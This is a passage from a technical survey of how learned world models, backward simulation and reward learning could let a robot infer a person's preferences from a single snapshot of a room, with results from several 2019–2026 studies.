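| Policy | Learned inside the model | Planned in TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel | Planned towards a goal image | Learned inside the model |
| Backward policy | No | No | No | No |

Deep RLSP needs a separate simulator for its forward runs. A world model's forward dynamics can replace that simulator because they can start from any latent state, including one that the program has only simulated. The program can also train policies inside the model, using θ·φ(s) as the reward in place of a known reward or a goal image.

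None of the families includes either backward model as standard. DreamerV3's parts all describe the present or the future. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) lists them as a memory, an encoder, a decoder, and predictors for the dynamics, the reward and whether the episode continues.

### Strong agents with weak simulators

A world model can help train an excellent agent and still be a poor simulator. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five world-model agents to play Pong, froze their world models, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They tested the new policies in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. They also had a separate policy play inside each frozen model and looked at the resulting video.

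| Model | Original agent's score | New policy's score | One failure visible in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | The ball disappears |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | The player's paddle disappears |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | The ball and paddle collide in an impossible way |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | The ball reverses direction for no reason |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | The paddle does not follow the actions |

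The original agents may have succeeded because they kept playing the real game. Each round of play supplied new data about the policy's current behavior, so the model only had to be accurate for that behavior. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models at earlier stages while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, and Simulus didn't get worse at all, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

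These models were fairly small, and each was trained once, on only 100,000 steps of play, so larger ones may do better. But the problem extends beyond Pong. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 26 Atari games with four of the models, and for each model the new policy did worse than the original agent in at least 22 games.

Preference inference requires a new policy each time the reward changes, and a robot that learned from recordings can't gather fresh data for each one. Its model must therefore predict the results of new policies without fresh data, which these models did badly. Deep RLSP's own recurrent model failed in the same way.

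A world model that responds weakly to actions, as STORM does, is especially harmful here, because an intact vase is no evidence that Alice took care if the simulated vase survives whatever she does. Varied scenery makes this failure more likely. Shi and colleagues gave the scenes in a two-room navigation task 36 visual styles, which is far less variety than real homes have. A model trained without action prediction succeeded 53% of the time, and adding action prediction raised this to 97%.

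Long simulations also drift. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) points out that a predictor which shrinks the differences between states by only 1% per step will have shrunk them by about 40% after 50 steps. The paper measured this shrinkage in two ordinary predictors, a simple network and a transformer. After 30 simulated steps of a swinging pendulum, the distance between trajectories that started from different states was 81% of the true distance for the simple network and 86% for the transformer. By then, the predictors' estimates of the angle were wrong by more than a radian on average, only slightly better than assuming that the pendulum hadn't moved.

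A longer memory doesn't necessarily help. In *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), an agent walked through a grid of rooms for 512 steps, and the model predicted the contents of each room when the agent returned to it. A longer history improved the agent's performance if it contained the true rooms, but not if it contained the model's own predictions. A simulated past consists entirely of predictions, apart from the snapshot. Dreamer 4 has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change in its simulations. That would be a serious problem for a robot trying to work out what Alice did with her cups.

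### Substitutes for a backward model

The most direct solution is to train the same architecture on reversed recordings. For a latent model, the loss would be

‖predicted earlier latent state − encoded earlier latent state‖²,

with the later state and the action as input. The reverse world model for DreamerV3, mentioned earlier, works much like this. *Retrodictive Forecasting* (2026) applies the idea to single-variable time series, training a network to reconstruct 32 earlier values from the 16 that follow. It also gives the network a random latent variable, so that it can generate several different pasts for the same future. A backward policy could learn from the same recordings by predicting each action from the state that resulted.

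The simulated pasts would still reflect the habits in the training data. Given a clean kitchen, a reversed model trained on baking videos might generate a past in which somebody had just cleared up after making a cake. Hafner and colleagues guarded against a similar bias in forward prediction. They trained their policy partly on clips selected for success, but excluded those clips from the dynamics loss in that stage so that the model's predictions would not be too optimistic.

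An inverse dynamics model, such as the one in *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026), can't serve as a backward policy, because it needs the earlier state as well as the later one. The robot could, however, change the order in which it samples:

P(earlier state, action | current state) = P(earlier state | current state) × P(action | earlier state, current state).

Deep RLSP samples the action first and then the earlier state. A reversed video model could supply the earlier state without being given the action, and an inverse dynamics model could then identify the action. The program would still need the action to check how well the simulated past fits its current guess at Alice's reward. Without that check, it would reconstruct what people in the videos usually do and attribute their preferences to her.

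LeHami, the model that Yalovetzky and colleagues propose, can run backwards without separate training. It divides the latent state into a part q that behaves like a position and a part p that behaves like a momentum. A step has three stages:

1. Change p by an amount that depends only on q and the action.
2. Change q by an amount that depends only on the new p.
3. Change p again, by an amount that depends only on the new q and the action.

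The program can undo a step by subtracting the same amounts in reverse order. In tests with two simulated pendulums, one driven by a motor, LeHami recovered the earlier angles about as well as it predicted later ones, for up to 20 steps. It also avoided the shrinking that affected the ordinary predictors.

But LeHami needs the recorded actions and calculates momentum from the last four images, while the robot has one image and no record of Alice's actions. Yalovetzky and colleagues note that LeHami can't model systems with heavy friction, so it doesn't suit a cup that has slid to rest on a table.

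A third option needs only a forward model. The program proposes several earlier states, such as one with the cup on the left shelf and one with it on the right, and searches for actions that lead from each to the snapshot. LeWorldModel's planner already performs this kind of search if we give it a possible past as the starting point and s0 as the goal. The program could then score each path it finds as

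p(starting state) × Π π(action | state) × exp(−‖final latent state − latent state of s0‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how close to the snapshot a path has to end. The first two factors are the ones that RLSP uses for the probability of a past when the dynamics are deterministic.

The search would be practical over short horizons. With the standard settings, Zu and colleagues' planner simulates 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, which takes 0.69 seconds in total on a desktop graphics card. Searching from a thousand starting states would take about 12 minutes. Only the policy π depends on the reward, so the program could keep the paths and recalculate their scores whenever θ changed.

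However, a planner searches for the path that ends closest to its goal, whereas the inference needs a fair sample of what Alice might have done. The planner could easily miss an ordinary detour around the vase. This planner also covers only 25 environment steps, far too few to reconstruct an afternoon, and the inference still needs a way to propose starting states. The features matter too, because if the latent state doesn't record whether the vase is whole, a path that breaks it will match the snapshot just as well as one that doesn't.

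For models with a limited set of states, *AI in a vat* (2025) shows how to calculate the exact probability of each past state from the actions and outcomes that followed. It also proves substantial restrictions on turning such a model into one that runs in reverse. Calculating beliefs about the past therefore doesn't require a reversible model, but a robot with only a snapshot would have to sum over all the actions Alice might have taken.

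### Features fixed before the reward is known

Most agents with world models have a task, and training often fits their features to it. This is a disadvantage when inferring preferences, because the robot has to represent the vase before it has any reason to think the vase matters. The problem is worst in TD-MPC2, which has no reconstruction term. If its only task is to reach the purple door, none of its three errors requires the latent state to record whether the vase is whole. DreamerV3 also learns from the reward, but it has to reconstruct the image, so its latent state keeps much information that is irrelevant to the task.

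LeWorldModel and DINO-WM don't use rewards. Dreamer 4 doesn't use them in the first stage of training, but the second stage trains the model to predict rewards for a set of tasks. A robot inferring preferences should therefore take its features from the first stage. DreamerV3 can also learn without a reward, as in Keller and colleagues' experiments.

In those experiments, the performance gap was small when the input already consisted of measurements of the body and much larger in Craftax, where the agent has to make tools in the right order. But features may explain only part of the gap in Craftax, because an agent exploring without a goal may never gather the materials for the later tools, which leaves its model with no data on them. Reconstruction generally worked better than the two alternatives in these tests, including the version without a decoder that had done better on tiny objects,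 possibly because a model trained without a specified task benefits from keeping as much information as possible.

The results from the exploring agents also suggest how to collect better data than random movement provides. Rewarding an agent for finding things it can't yet predict worked best overall. A robot rewarded this way would eventually break vases to learn how they break, so it should explore somewhere other than Alice's home.

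After exploration, Keller and colleagues let the best Craftax agent practise with the reward for 500,000 steps, and its world model learned from the reward too. The agent scored 15.8, while one trained from scratch scored 5.9. A model can therefore begin without a reward and adapt to one later. Adapting the model this way would be risky when inferring preferences, because the only available reward is the robot's own guess. If that guess left out the vase, adapting the features to the guess could remove the information needed to correct it.

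People could instead list the things that might matter without deciding how much each one matters. Lu and colleagues tried something similar after seeing how often world models got the ball wrong when simulating Pong. They used an image-segmentation program to mark the ball in the training images and added the average reconstruction error over the marked pixels to the loss. Because the error is averaged, a nine-pixel vase would count as much as a 400-pixel shadow. With the extra term, policies trained on the models' generated images scored 6 to 12 points higher for four of the five models, although even the best averaged −1. The fifth model, STORM, didn't improve, and its main problem was its response to actions.

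For a household robot, the list might include crockery, plants and pets, but this would work only for things that people can mark in an image. Alice may also want the oven off when nobody is home, and no group of pixels corresponds to that.

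## Have learned world models improved preference inference in practice?

World models have helped robots learn rewards from demonstrations, and have made learning rewards from people's judgements safer and sometimes more efficient. In both settings the robot has much more evidence than a single state, so the results only partly confirm Lindner and Shah's forecast that advances in model-based reinforcement learning would also help infer preferences from one state.

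The main case is MPAIL2 (Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning 2), which Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) tested on real robot arms in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. A person steers the arm through a task a few times, and MPAIL2 must infer a reward from the camera images and joint readings, without access to the person's commands.

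### A reward from recordings without actions

MPAIL2 starts with no pretrained parts. It trains an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward, a value estimate and a policy while the robot practises, and updates all of them after each episode.

The encoder turns two small images and the joint readings into 512 latent numbers. It shares a loss with the dynamics model:

loss = Σ_k ρ^k × ‖predicted latent state after k steps − encoded latent state after k steps‖²

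Here k runs up to 7, and ρ is 0.95, so errors further ahead count slightly less. The dynamics model takes its own predictions as input, so it trains on the same kind of compounding error that it will later produce during planning. The loss doesn't depend on the reward or the demonstrations. Training treats the encoded state as a fixed target to discourage the encoder from collapsing.

The reward is a neural network r(z, z′) that scores a pair of consecutive latent states. Training looks for the network that maximizes

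average r in the demonstrations − average r in the robot's own experience − β × gradient penalty.

The network therefore learns to give high rewards to changes that occur in the demonstrations and low rewards to changes that only the robot produces. The penalty keeps the network's slope close to 1, which stops it from increasing the gap between these rewards indefinitely by scaling them all up. As the robot improves, its behaviour looks more like the demonstrations, so the network has to detect subtler differences. The method is called "adversarial" because the network and the robot are trained against each other in this way.

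The objective is closely related to Deep RLSP's gradient. If r were a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the first two terms would be the average features in the demonstrations minus the average features in the robot's experience. Deep RLSP does the same subtraction, but uses simulated pasts in place of the demonstrations and the current policy's behaviour in place of everything the robot has done.

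To choose an action, the planner samples 512 sequences of seven actions, about 5% of them from the learned policy. The dynamics model predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner scores it as

Σ_k γ^k × predicted reward + γ^7 × predicted value.

The value accounts for everything after the seventh step. The planner samples new sequences around a weighted average of the best 64 and repeats this for five rounds. The robot then takes one action and plans again. It takes about ten actions per second, so each plan covers roughly 0.7 seconds.

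### Results on two robot arms

Han and colleagues report results from 96 training runs on real robots. They trained each method three times per task, with different random seeds, and tested it in 50 trials per task. The robot had 10 demonstrations for pushing a block and for picking one up and placing it elsewhere, and 15 for putting a mug on a plate. The table gives percentage success rates at the best saved checkpoint, with those at the last checkpoint in brackets.

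| Method | Push a block | Pick and place | Mug on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 100 (62) | 82 (68) | 55 (35) |
| MPAIL2 without planning | 64 (34) | 16 (16) | 4 (2) |
| Without planning or a dynamics model | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Behaviour cloning | 94 (94) | 12 (12) | 34 (34) |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, so unlike MPAIL2, it needs demonstrations that include the commands. The robot trained with behaviour cloning often missed the block and then finished the movement with an empty gripper. After about ten minutes of practice, the robot trained with MPAIL2 had learned to go back and try again. It reached 82% on pick-and-place in under 40 minutes of training.

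The zeros in the third row partly reflect how little practice the robots had. In simulation, where training lasted longer, the version without planning or a dynamics model succeeded in 59% of attempts at pushing and 33% at picking and placing. So the world model seems to matter mostly because it makes learning fast enough for a real robot. But a world model isn't sufficient. A version that kept the model and the planner but updated the reward, value and policy only from recent experience never exceeded 4% success on simulated pushing from images. Han and colleagues didn't try that version on a real robot.

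The last row is a poor test of whether an inferred reward is better than a given one. The method in that row received both the actions and a reward, but Han and colleagues note that it normally gets more practice and that its earlier successes relied on pretrained visual encoders.

The choice of checkpoint matters more. The researchers picked the best checkpoint afterwards, using records of success that a household robot wouldn't have. At the last checkpoint, MPAIL2 is still far ahead on pick-and-place, but only about as good as behaviour cloning with the mug and clearly worse at pushing. One possible reason is that the inferred reward becomes too strict for the robot to satisfy. Their analysis of simulated pushing suggests another reason. After 200 rounds of training, the planner succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 36% for the policy alone. By round 500, the planner had fallen to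 34% and the policy had risen to 63%. The reward agreed with the true score as well as before, so the planner's search was at fault.

The transfer experiments are especially relevant to a robot that serves different people, because they test whether it can keep its world model when the task changes. A robot that had learned to push a block one way had to learn to push it the other way. It reached 90% after 20 minutes when it started from the earlier networks, while a robot starting from scratch needed 50 minutes to reach 88%. On pick-and-place, transfer raised the best result from 53% to 94%. Keeping only the encoder and dynamics model, with a new reward, value and policy, worked about as well as keeping everything. The results at the last checkpoints were again weaker, with transfer raising pick-and-place only from 43% to 47% and lowering pushing from 80% to 64%.

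In another test, the demonstrations consisted only of video from a camera fixed to the table. MPAIL2 learned to push the block with 63% success, compared with 26% for behaviour cloning, which was also given the demonstrated actions. But the videos showed the robot's own arm. In a video of Alice, the reward network could distinguish her from the robot by her hands alone, so it might learn to reward the presence of human hands.

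### What happened to the features and the imagined rewards

MPAIL2 trains its encoder without the reward. Han and colleagues tested whether this matters by letting the reward and value losses train the encoder too, as TD-MPC2 does, in the simulated pushing task. They scaled the losses so that no single one dominated. In four of five runs, the latent states of the demonstrations collapsed to almost a single point for part of the training. During that time, the reward network couldn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, so it had nothing to learn from. The ordinary version never collapsed and averaged 244 successes during training, compared with 100 for the modified version.

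TD-MPC2's reward is known and fixed, whereas an inferred reward keeps changing and is mostly wrong at first. The evidence comes from only one simulated task, but it supports the earlier concern about adapting features to the robot's own guess. It also suggests that the features don't have to be frozen. MPAIL2's encoder keeps learning throughout, at a tenth of the usual learning rate, while Lindner and Shah got worse results when they kept training theirs.

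Predicted rewards became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted. Han and colleagues tested a model trained on the real pushing task on later episodes, comparing the rewards of predicted states with those of the states that actually followed. The error was 7% of the reward's usual spread within an episode at one step ahead, and 43% at seven steps. Errors of this size are tolerable for a planner that corrects itself ten times a second, but too large for reconstructing several hours of events.

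The model's predictions also depended only modestly on the robot's actions. Replacing the action the robot had taken with another one from the planner raised the one-step error by about 9%. Some of the replacements were probably similar to the original, so the test may understate this dependence. Still, a weak response to actions was also STORM's main problem in Pong, and it matters even more when inferring preferences.

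A comparison with untrained reward networks showed that a learned reward can easily look better than it is. In the later episodes, the average learned reward was higher when the block ended up closer to its goal. But rewards from untrained networks correlated with the block's final distance from the goal about as strongly, some in the right direction and some in the wrong one, because almost anything computed from an image of the table changes with the block's position. Training did get the direction right at every checkpoint, but the strength of the correlation was not evidence that the network had learned the goal. Anyone testing rewards inferred from a snapshot should make the same comparison.

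One simulation result is mildly encouraging for inference from states. Han and colleagues replaced a reward on consecutive states with a reward on a state and an action. The robot succeeded just as often, but late in training only the reward on consecutive states ranked episodes better than chance (a rank correlation of 0.27, against 0.00 for the other reward). By then, the robot moved like the demonstrator whether or not it succeeded, so its actions were less informative about success than the states that followed.

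### Simulated events for people to judge

A world model can also generate events for people to evaluate. For example, a robot can show Alice a simulated clip of the vase breaking to find out whether she minds.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, an early method of this kind. ReQueST learns a forward dynamics model and a generator of starting states, uses them to synthesize trajectories, and asks a person to label the states with rewards. Some trajectories are chosen because their reward is uncertain, and others because they differ from those already shown. ReQueST also looks for trajectories with very high predicted rewards, which expose behaviour that would exploit a mistake in the learned reward, and for ones with very low predicted rewards, so that the person can label dangerous states without the robot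 entering them.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, asked for comparisons instead of labels and took the trajectories from the planner. A planner of this kind simulates many action sequences and improves them over several rounds, so it produces both bad and good attempts at no extra cost. The program then selects the pairs with the highest

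information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward were known.

Suppose half of the reward networks in an ensemble assign a 95% probability to Alice preferring the first clip, and the other half assign a 95% probability to her preferring the second. Her answer then provides about 0.71 bits of information about which half is probably right. If every network instead assigns each clip a 50% probability, her answer is just as uncertain but provides no information about which networks are right, because they all predicted it equally well.

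In a simple maze, with 60 comparisons, this method reached the goal every time after 30 practice runs, while PEBBLE, a model-free method, needed 200. But the dynamics model had already required 1,000 runs of random movement, and PEBBLE had used only 150 to explore, so this method took 1,030 runs in total and PEBBLE took 350. Liu and colleagues point out that one dynamics model can serve many users. By these figures, the two methods would need the same number of runs at five users, if PEBBLE could also reuse its exploration. In a version of the maze with images as input, the method succeeded 25% of the time, or 69% with ten demonstrations, and PEBBLE never succeeded despite more practice. A program answered all the comparisons and made no mistakes.

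The latest of these methods used human answers. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (July 2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues trained a VAE and a recurrent dynamics model on 600 recorded episodes of a car-racing game. A person then drove inside the learned model for five minutes and made some mistakes on purpose, such as going onto the grass. The program, DROPJ, cut these drives into short clips and presented them in pairs, with questions about whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better.

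The answers set the target probabilities for the usual comparison formula. The reward network is trained to give a clip a probability of 1 of being preferred if it is the only safe one, but only 0.75 if both are safe and it is the better one. The 0.75 target corresponds to a difference in total reward of ln 3, or about 1.1, while training toward a target of 1 keeps increasing the difference. The learned reward therefore tends to put safety ahead of speed.

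Answering 500 questions took about 66 minutes. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on the same game, its safest and nearly best-scoring version needed 3,675 labels, which took about 102 minutes to answer, plus a four-hour wait while the computer synthesized clips. Letting a person drive replaced that wait with five minutes of play and produced more varied clips. Human driving raised the score only slightly (p = 0.06), and most of the improvement came from asking for comparisons.

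The safety questions kept the car on the road but made it somewhat slower. With a second person's answers, the car scored 2,086 on average and stayed off the grass in every test. An agent trained on the game's true reward scored about 2,800, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. DROPJ's car made all its training mistakes inside the model.

Imperfections in the world model wasted some of the annotators' time. Both annotators skipped the same 172 of 600 questions, some because the clips contained things the model had hallucinated and others because the choice was unclear. RENEW would use such judgements of realism to repair the dynamics. Planning still worked with a surprisingly poor model. When trained on 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the model could barely reproduce a turn, but the car still drove fairly well and mostly stayed on the road. With ten episodes,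 planning no longer worked.

The features were a weak point here too. Changing the colour of either the grass or the road did little harm, but changing both made the car drive much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues suspect that the reward network had learned to assign more reward to grey than to green. In a home, a robot with a similar reward might protect blue vases and ignore white ones. A racing game with two annotators also differs greatly from a household, and the figure of 2,086 is better evidence that the procedure works than of how well it would scale.

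### Do dynamics-aware features reduce the number of labels?

Besides generating clips, a dynamics model can supply the features for a reward. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress a state and an action into features that predict the next latent state. This training uses every transition the agent experiences, labeled or not. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, as in Deep RLSP, but it is learned from comparisons.

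The table gives scores as a fraction of what an agent achieves with the true reward, averaged over ten runs. The last column lists two versions: one learns to predict the next latent state directly, and the other learns to pick it out from alternatives.

| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | With dynamics-aware features, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
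| Four-legged walking | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.31 |
| Cheetah running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.70 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their method needs a tenth of the labels. That is roughly right for walking, although the second version of the method did worse than PEBBLE on the four-legged walking task. For the cheetah, performance with 50 labels didn't quite match performance with 500. Results varied considerably between runs. In a control experiment with 50 labels, training the reward network on altered copies of images, a task that involves no dynamics, made almost no difference. This supports the explanation that the improvement comes from dynamics.

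The benefits were smaller when a robot arm had to handle objects. On the button-pressing task, the second version raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 labels but made no difference with 10,000. The first version's features collapsed on these tasks because consecutive states were so similar. A home would pose the same problem, since almost nothing in a room changes from one moment to the next.

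Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, used a world model to work out which moments in a clip a comparison was about. If Alice prefers one clip to another, her answer doesn't reveal which of its fifty steps she liked. Their world model is a transformer, which gives each earlier step an attention weight when it predicts the next one. The method treats these weights as a measure of importance and sets a target for the reward at each step:

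target reward at step t = attention weight of step t × predicted total reward of the clip

Training then balances these targets against the person's answers. On some robot-arm tasks, the method reached 80% success with as little as half the usual feedback. Across all the arm tasks, the average success score rose from 0.56 with PEBBLE to 0.66. When Verma and Metcalf added information about dynamics without the attention weights, it helped less, so dynamics explain only part of the gain. With the attention targets but no preferences, the agent learned nothing.

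The method assumes that whatever helps predict the future also matters to people. A vase is a plausible exception. Once it has broken, the pieces just lie on the floor, so the moment of breaking may do little to help predict what comes next.

In both studies, programs answered the questions according to a known reward. The results are good evidence that dynamics can make each label more useful, but people's answers may depend on factors that the simulated answers don't include.

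### Why a single state is harder

None of these experiments tests whether a modern world model can infer preferences from a single state. Lindner and Shah's attempt with a recurrent state-space model failed in 2021, but that doesn't rule out success with current models.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of learning a reward from people into demonstrations, goals and preferences. Alice's room doesn't fit well into any of these, but it is closest to a goal. A goal is also a state, and the robot typically gets a reward for reaching it or getting nearer. But somebody has to choose a goal, whereas Alice may have left the room in the middle of something. AverageFeatures in effect treats the snapshot as a goal, which explains its mistake about the spare battery.

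Demonstrations show change over time, which a snapshot doesn't. MPAIL2's ten pick-and-place demonstrations contain 1,025 transitions between states. Its reward network takes two consecutive states as input, so it can't be applied to a snapshot. If it took one state at a time instead, it would probably learn to penalize broken vases once the robot had broken some. However, it would also penalize anything else that differed from the snapshot, much like the penalty for changed features that failed with the toy train.

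The direction of simulation is different too. MPAIL2 and DROPJ both predict forwards from a state the robot has observed, and new observations soon correct their mistakes. In MPAIL2, the robot also keeps retraining its dynamics model on the results of its latest behaviour. A simulated past can't be corrected in this way, because the robot can't go back to observe what happened.

Still, MPAIL2 could make part of the problem easier. Its reward depends only on pairs of consecutive states, so a backward model could simulate pasts to replace the demonstrations without identifying Alice's actions. The backward model would remain biased towards the habits in its training data.

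Learning preferences from comparisons requires only a forward model, with no need to infer the past. A robot could encode the snapshot of Alice's room, simulate what would happen if it took the short way to the purple door, and ask her whether she would prefer the detour. At DROPJ's pace, she would need about eight seconds to answer. But the snapshot would only be the simulation's starting point, and the evidence about her preferences would come from her answer.

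## Can preferences be read from a state without simulating the past?

The robot reconstructs the past only to infer a reward from a single state. A neural network could learn to make that inference directly from examples, much as it can learn to estimate people's ages from photographs without simulating how faces grow old.

In the three-trip vase example, the three kinds of people put weights of −3, 0 and +3 on a broken vase. Suppose the three kinds were equally common, and we had photographs of many rooms, each taken after someone had crossed the room three times, along with that person's true weight. A network trained on these with squared error would learn the average weight for each kind of photograph, −2.6 if the vase is whole and +1.3 if it is broken. A perfect simulation of the past would give the same averages, but the network would not have to learn that collisions break vases.

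### Training on behaviour with known rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, turn this idea into a general method. The training data cover many tasks. For each one, there are recordings of somebody's behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. One network, f, compresses the recordings into a short description of the task, and another, g, uses that description to predict the reward of any state. Training minimizes the average of

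[g(s, f(recordings)) − true reward of s]².

For a new task, the robot gets only the recordings, and trains its policy on the predicted rewards.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the predicted reward converges to the average of all the rewards the person might have, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. This average is enough for choosing a policy because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that is best for the average reward is also best on average over the possible rewards. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the right answer, that training finds the best fit, and that the new person's behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data.

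The method doesn't assume that people act sensibly. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the recordings only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. The resulting policies scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three imitation methods scored zero or less. In principle, the method could also handle the Alice who thinks her vase is unbreakable, as long as the training data included enough people with similar misconceptions.

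The price is a large number of labels. The table gives scores for recordings in which the arm circled around the wrong position.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

For reaching, 1,280 tasks with 100 labels each gave better results than 80 tasks with 10,000 each, despite having less than a sixth as many labels in total. For pick and place, the difference is within the noise. If homes are similar, collecting a few labels from each of many homes would be better than collecting many from a few. The labels also have to cover the states the robot will visit. Where they didn't, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the policy exploited these errors.

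A single snapshot fits the formal definition as a recording with one observation, so the guarantee would still hold. But the guarantee covers only the best answer that the snapshot allows, and in the case of Alice's carpet it allows none. Schwarzer and colleagues tested only longer recordings and, in gridworlds, complete policies.

It is also unclear where we would get thousands of homes whose residents' reward functions we know. Residents could rate different states of their own homes, but using a snapshot was meant to avoid asking them questions. Alternatively, a program could invent residents with known rewards, simulate their lives and save the final states. This would need only a forward dynamics model, not the backward models that were among the hardest parts of Deep RLSP to get right. But the program would still simulate the past, only earlier, during training. If vases never broke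 in its simulator, whole vases would be equally common under every reward, and the network would learn to ignore them.

What the network learns would also depend on the circumstances of its training homes. If the residents of those homes had crossed the room only once, it would learn a weight of −1.8 for a whole vase. It would then infer the same weight for Alice however long she had lived in her home, unless it was also told how long and had learned how to use that information.

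Fewer labels are enough if the features already contain the relevant information. In an early example, *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) trained an agent to collect apples near a simulated human, who became angry and took them back if the agent took too many. Wichers then used 50 labelled states to train a classifier to predict from the agent's internal features whether the human was satisfied. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random satisfied state above a random unsatisfied one, was 0.93, compared with 0.80 for a classifier that used the image. A classifier that used features from an autoencoder reached only 0.60, even though the autoencoder's reconstructions were good enough to count the apples.

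When the agent was not penalized for the human's anger, its features were no better than the image. The useful features therefore came from the agent having a reason to predict the human's reactions. The experiment is only a small precedent, because it used one gridworld and the simulated human always objected to the same thing, so the classifier didn't have to work out what a particular person wanted.

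### Snapshots as examples of success

Another approach skips the reward and treats observed states as examples of a finished task. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, train a classifier to predict whether an action will eventually lead to a state like the examples. If C is its output, the ratio C/(1 − C) estimates the probability of future success. The training target is 1 for the examples themselves. For an ordinary recorded transition it is

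γw / (1 + γw),

where w is the ratio at the next state and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and w is 0.5, the target is 0.31, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.45, or 90% of the next state's. Predicted success therefore spreads backwards through the recorded transitions, one step at a time, and the program doesn't need a dynamics model.

It does need to know how often people end up in each state anyway. By Bayes' rule,

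P(success | state) = P(state | success) × P(success) / P(state).

Suppose Alice's mugs are on the high shelf in 80% of the photographs of her tidy kitchen and on the low shelf in the rest. If she uses the two shelves equally often overall, a kitchen with the mugs on the high shelf is four times as likely to be how she wants it as one with them on the low shelf. If she uses the high shelf 80% of the time whether or not the kitchen is tidy, the photographs are no evidence that she prefers either shelf. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the examples alone can't show which is true.

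The default is to assume that the person visits states as often as they occur in the robot's data. This can go wrong when the person and the robot have different bodies. In one example, a person puts things away at eye level while the robot mostly practises with shelves near the floor, so the robot concludes that higher shelves are better. An alternative version prepares for the worst case over all possible visit frequencies.

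The denominator, P(state), serves much of the purpose that the dynamics serve in RLSP. Dust is as common in photographs of rooms that people like as in photographs of other rooms, so it cancels out. But in recordings of ordinary homes, nearly all vases are whole because nearly everyone takes care of them, so a whole vase is unremarkable and the robot learns nothing from it. The robot needs to know how often the vase would be whole if Alice didn't care, which it can't learn from recordings of people who do.

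Eysenbach and colleagues note that with only one example, the method reduces to reaching a goal state. This is close to what AverageFeatures assumes, and the method fails in similar cases. For example, a robot that treated the orchard snapshot as its goal would have no reason to add a third apple to the basket.

These methods also assume that the examples are successes. *CORE* (2026), a method for teaching robots from video, takes the last frames of demonstrations that somebody has labelled as successful and contrasts them with earlier frames and with the endings of failed attempts and other tasks. Alice's room has no such label, and she may have left halfway through baking.

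*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) notes that an example of a loaded dishwasher gives no information about the many actions needed to load it. This slows down a robot learning to load dishwashers, and it also leaves a robot inferring preferences with less evidence, because the work somebody put into a result indicates how much they wanted it.

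### Language models and arranged shelves

Language models have learned a lot about how people keep their homes, so they may not need thousands of labelled examples. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) tested this with arrangements made by 72 people. Each person arranged six sets of objects in a picture of one piece of furniture, such as a fridge, pantry or display shelf. A program then received five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and had to place the remaining objects where that person had.

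Their own method, ContextSortLM, has a language model write rules for each earlier arrangement, merge them into a list that allows several places for the same object, and use the list to complete the current arrangement. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) later tested a small network called PEM on the same task. PEM is trained from scratch on one person's five earlier arrangements. The paper's full method, APOLLO, uses the language model only when PEM's uncertainty is high.

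| Method | Evidence about the person | Objects placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| APOLLO (PEM and a language model) | Five earlier arrangements and the current one | 61% |
| ContextSortLM (language model) | Five earlier arrangements and the current one | 59% |
| PEM (small network) | Five earlier arrangements and the current one | 59% |
| TidyBot (language model) | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
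| ConSOR (network trained on other people's arrangements) | The current arrangement | 37%, or 31% on unfamiliar kinds of furniture |

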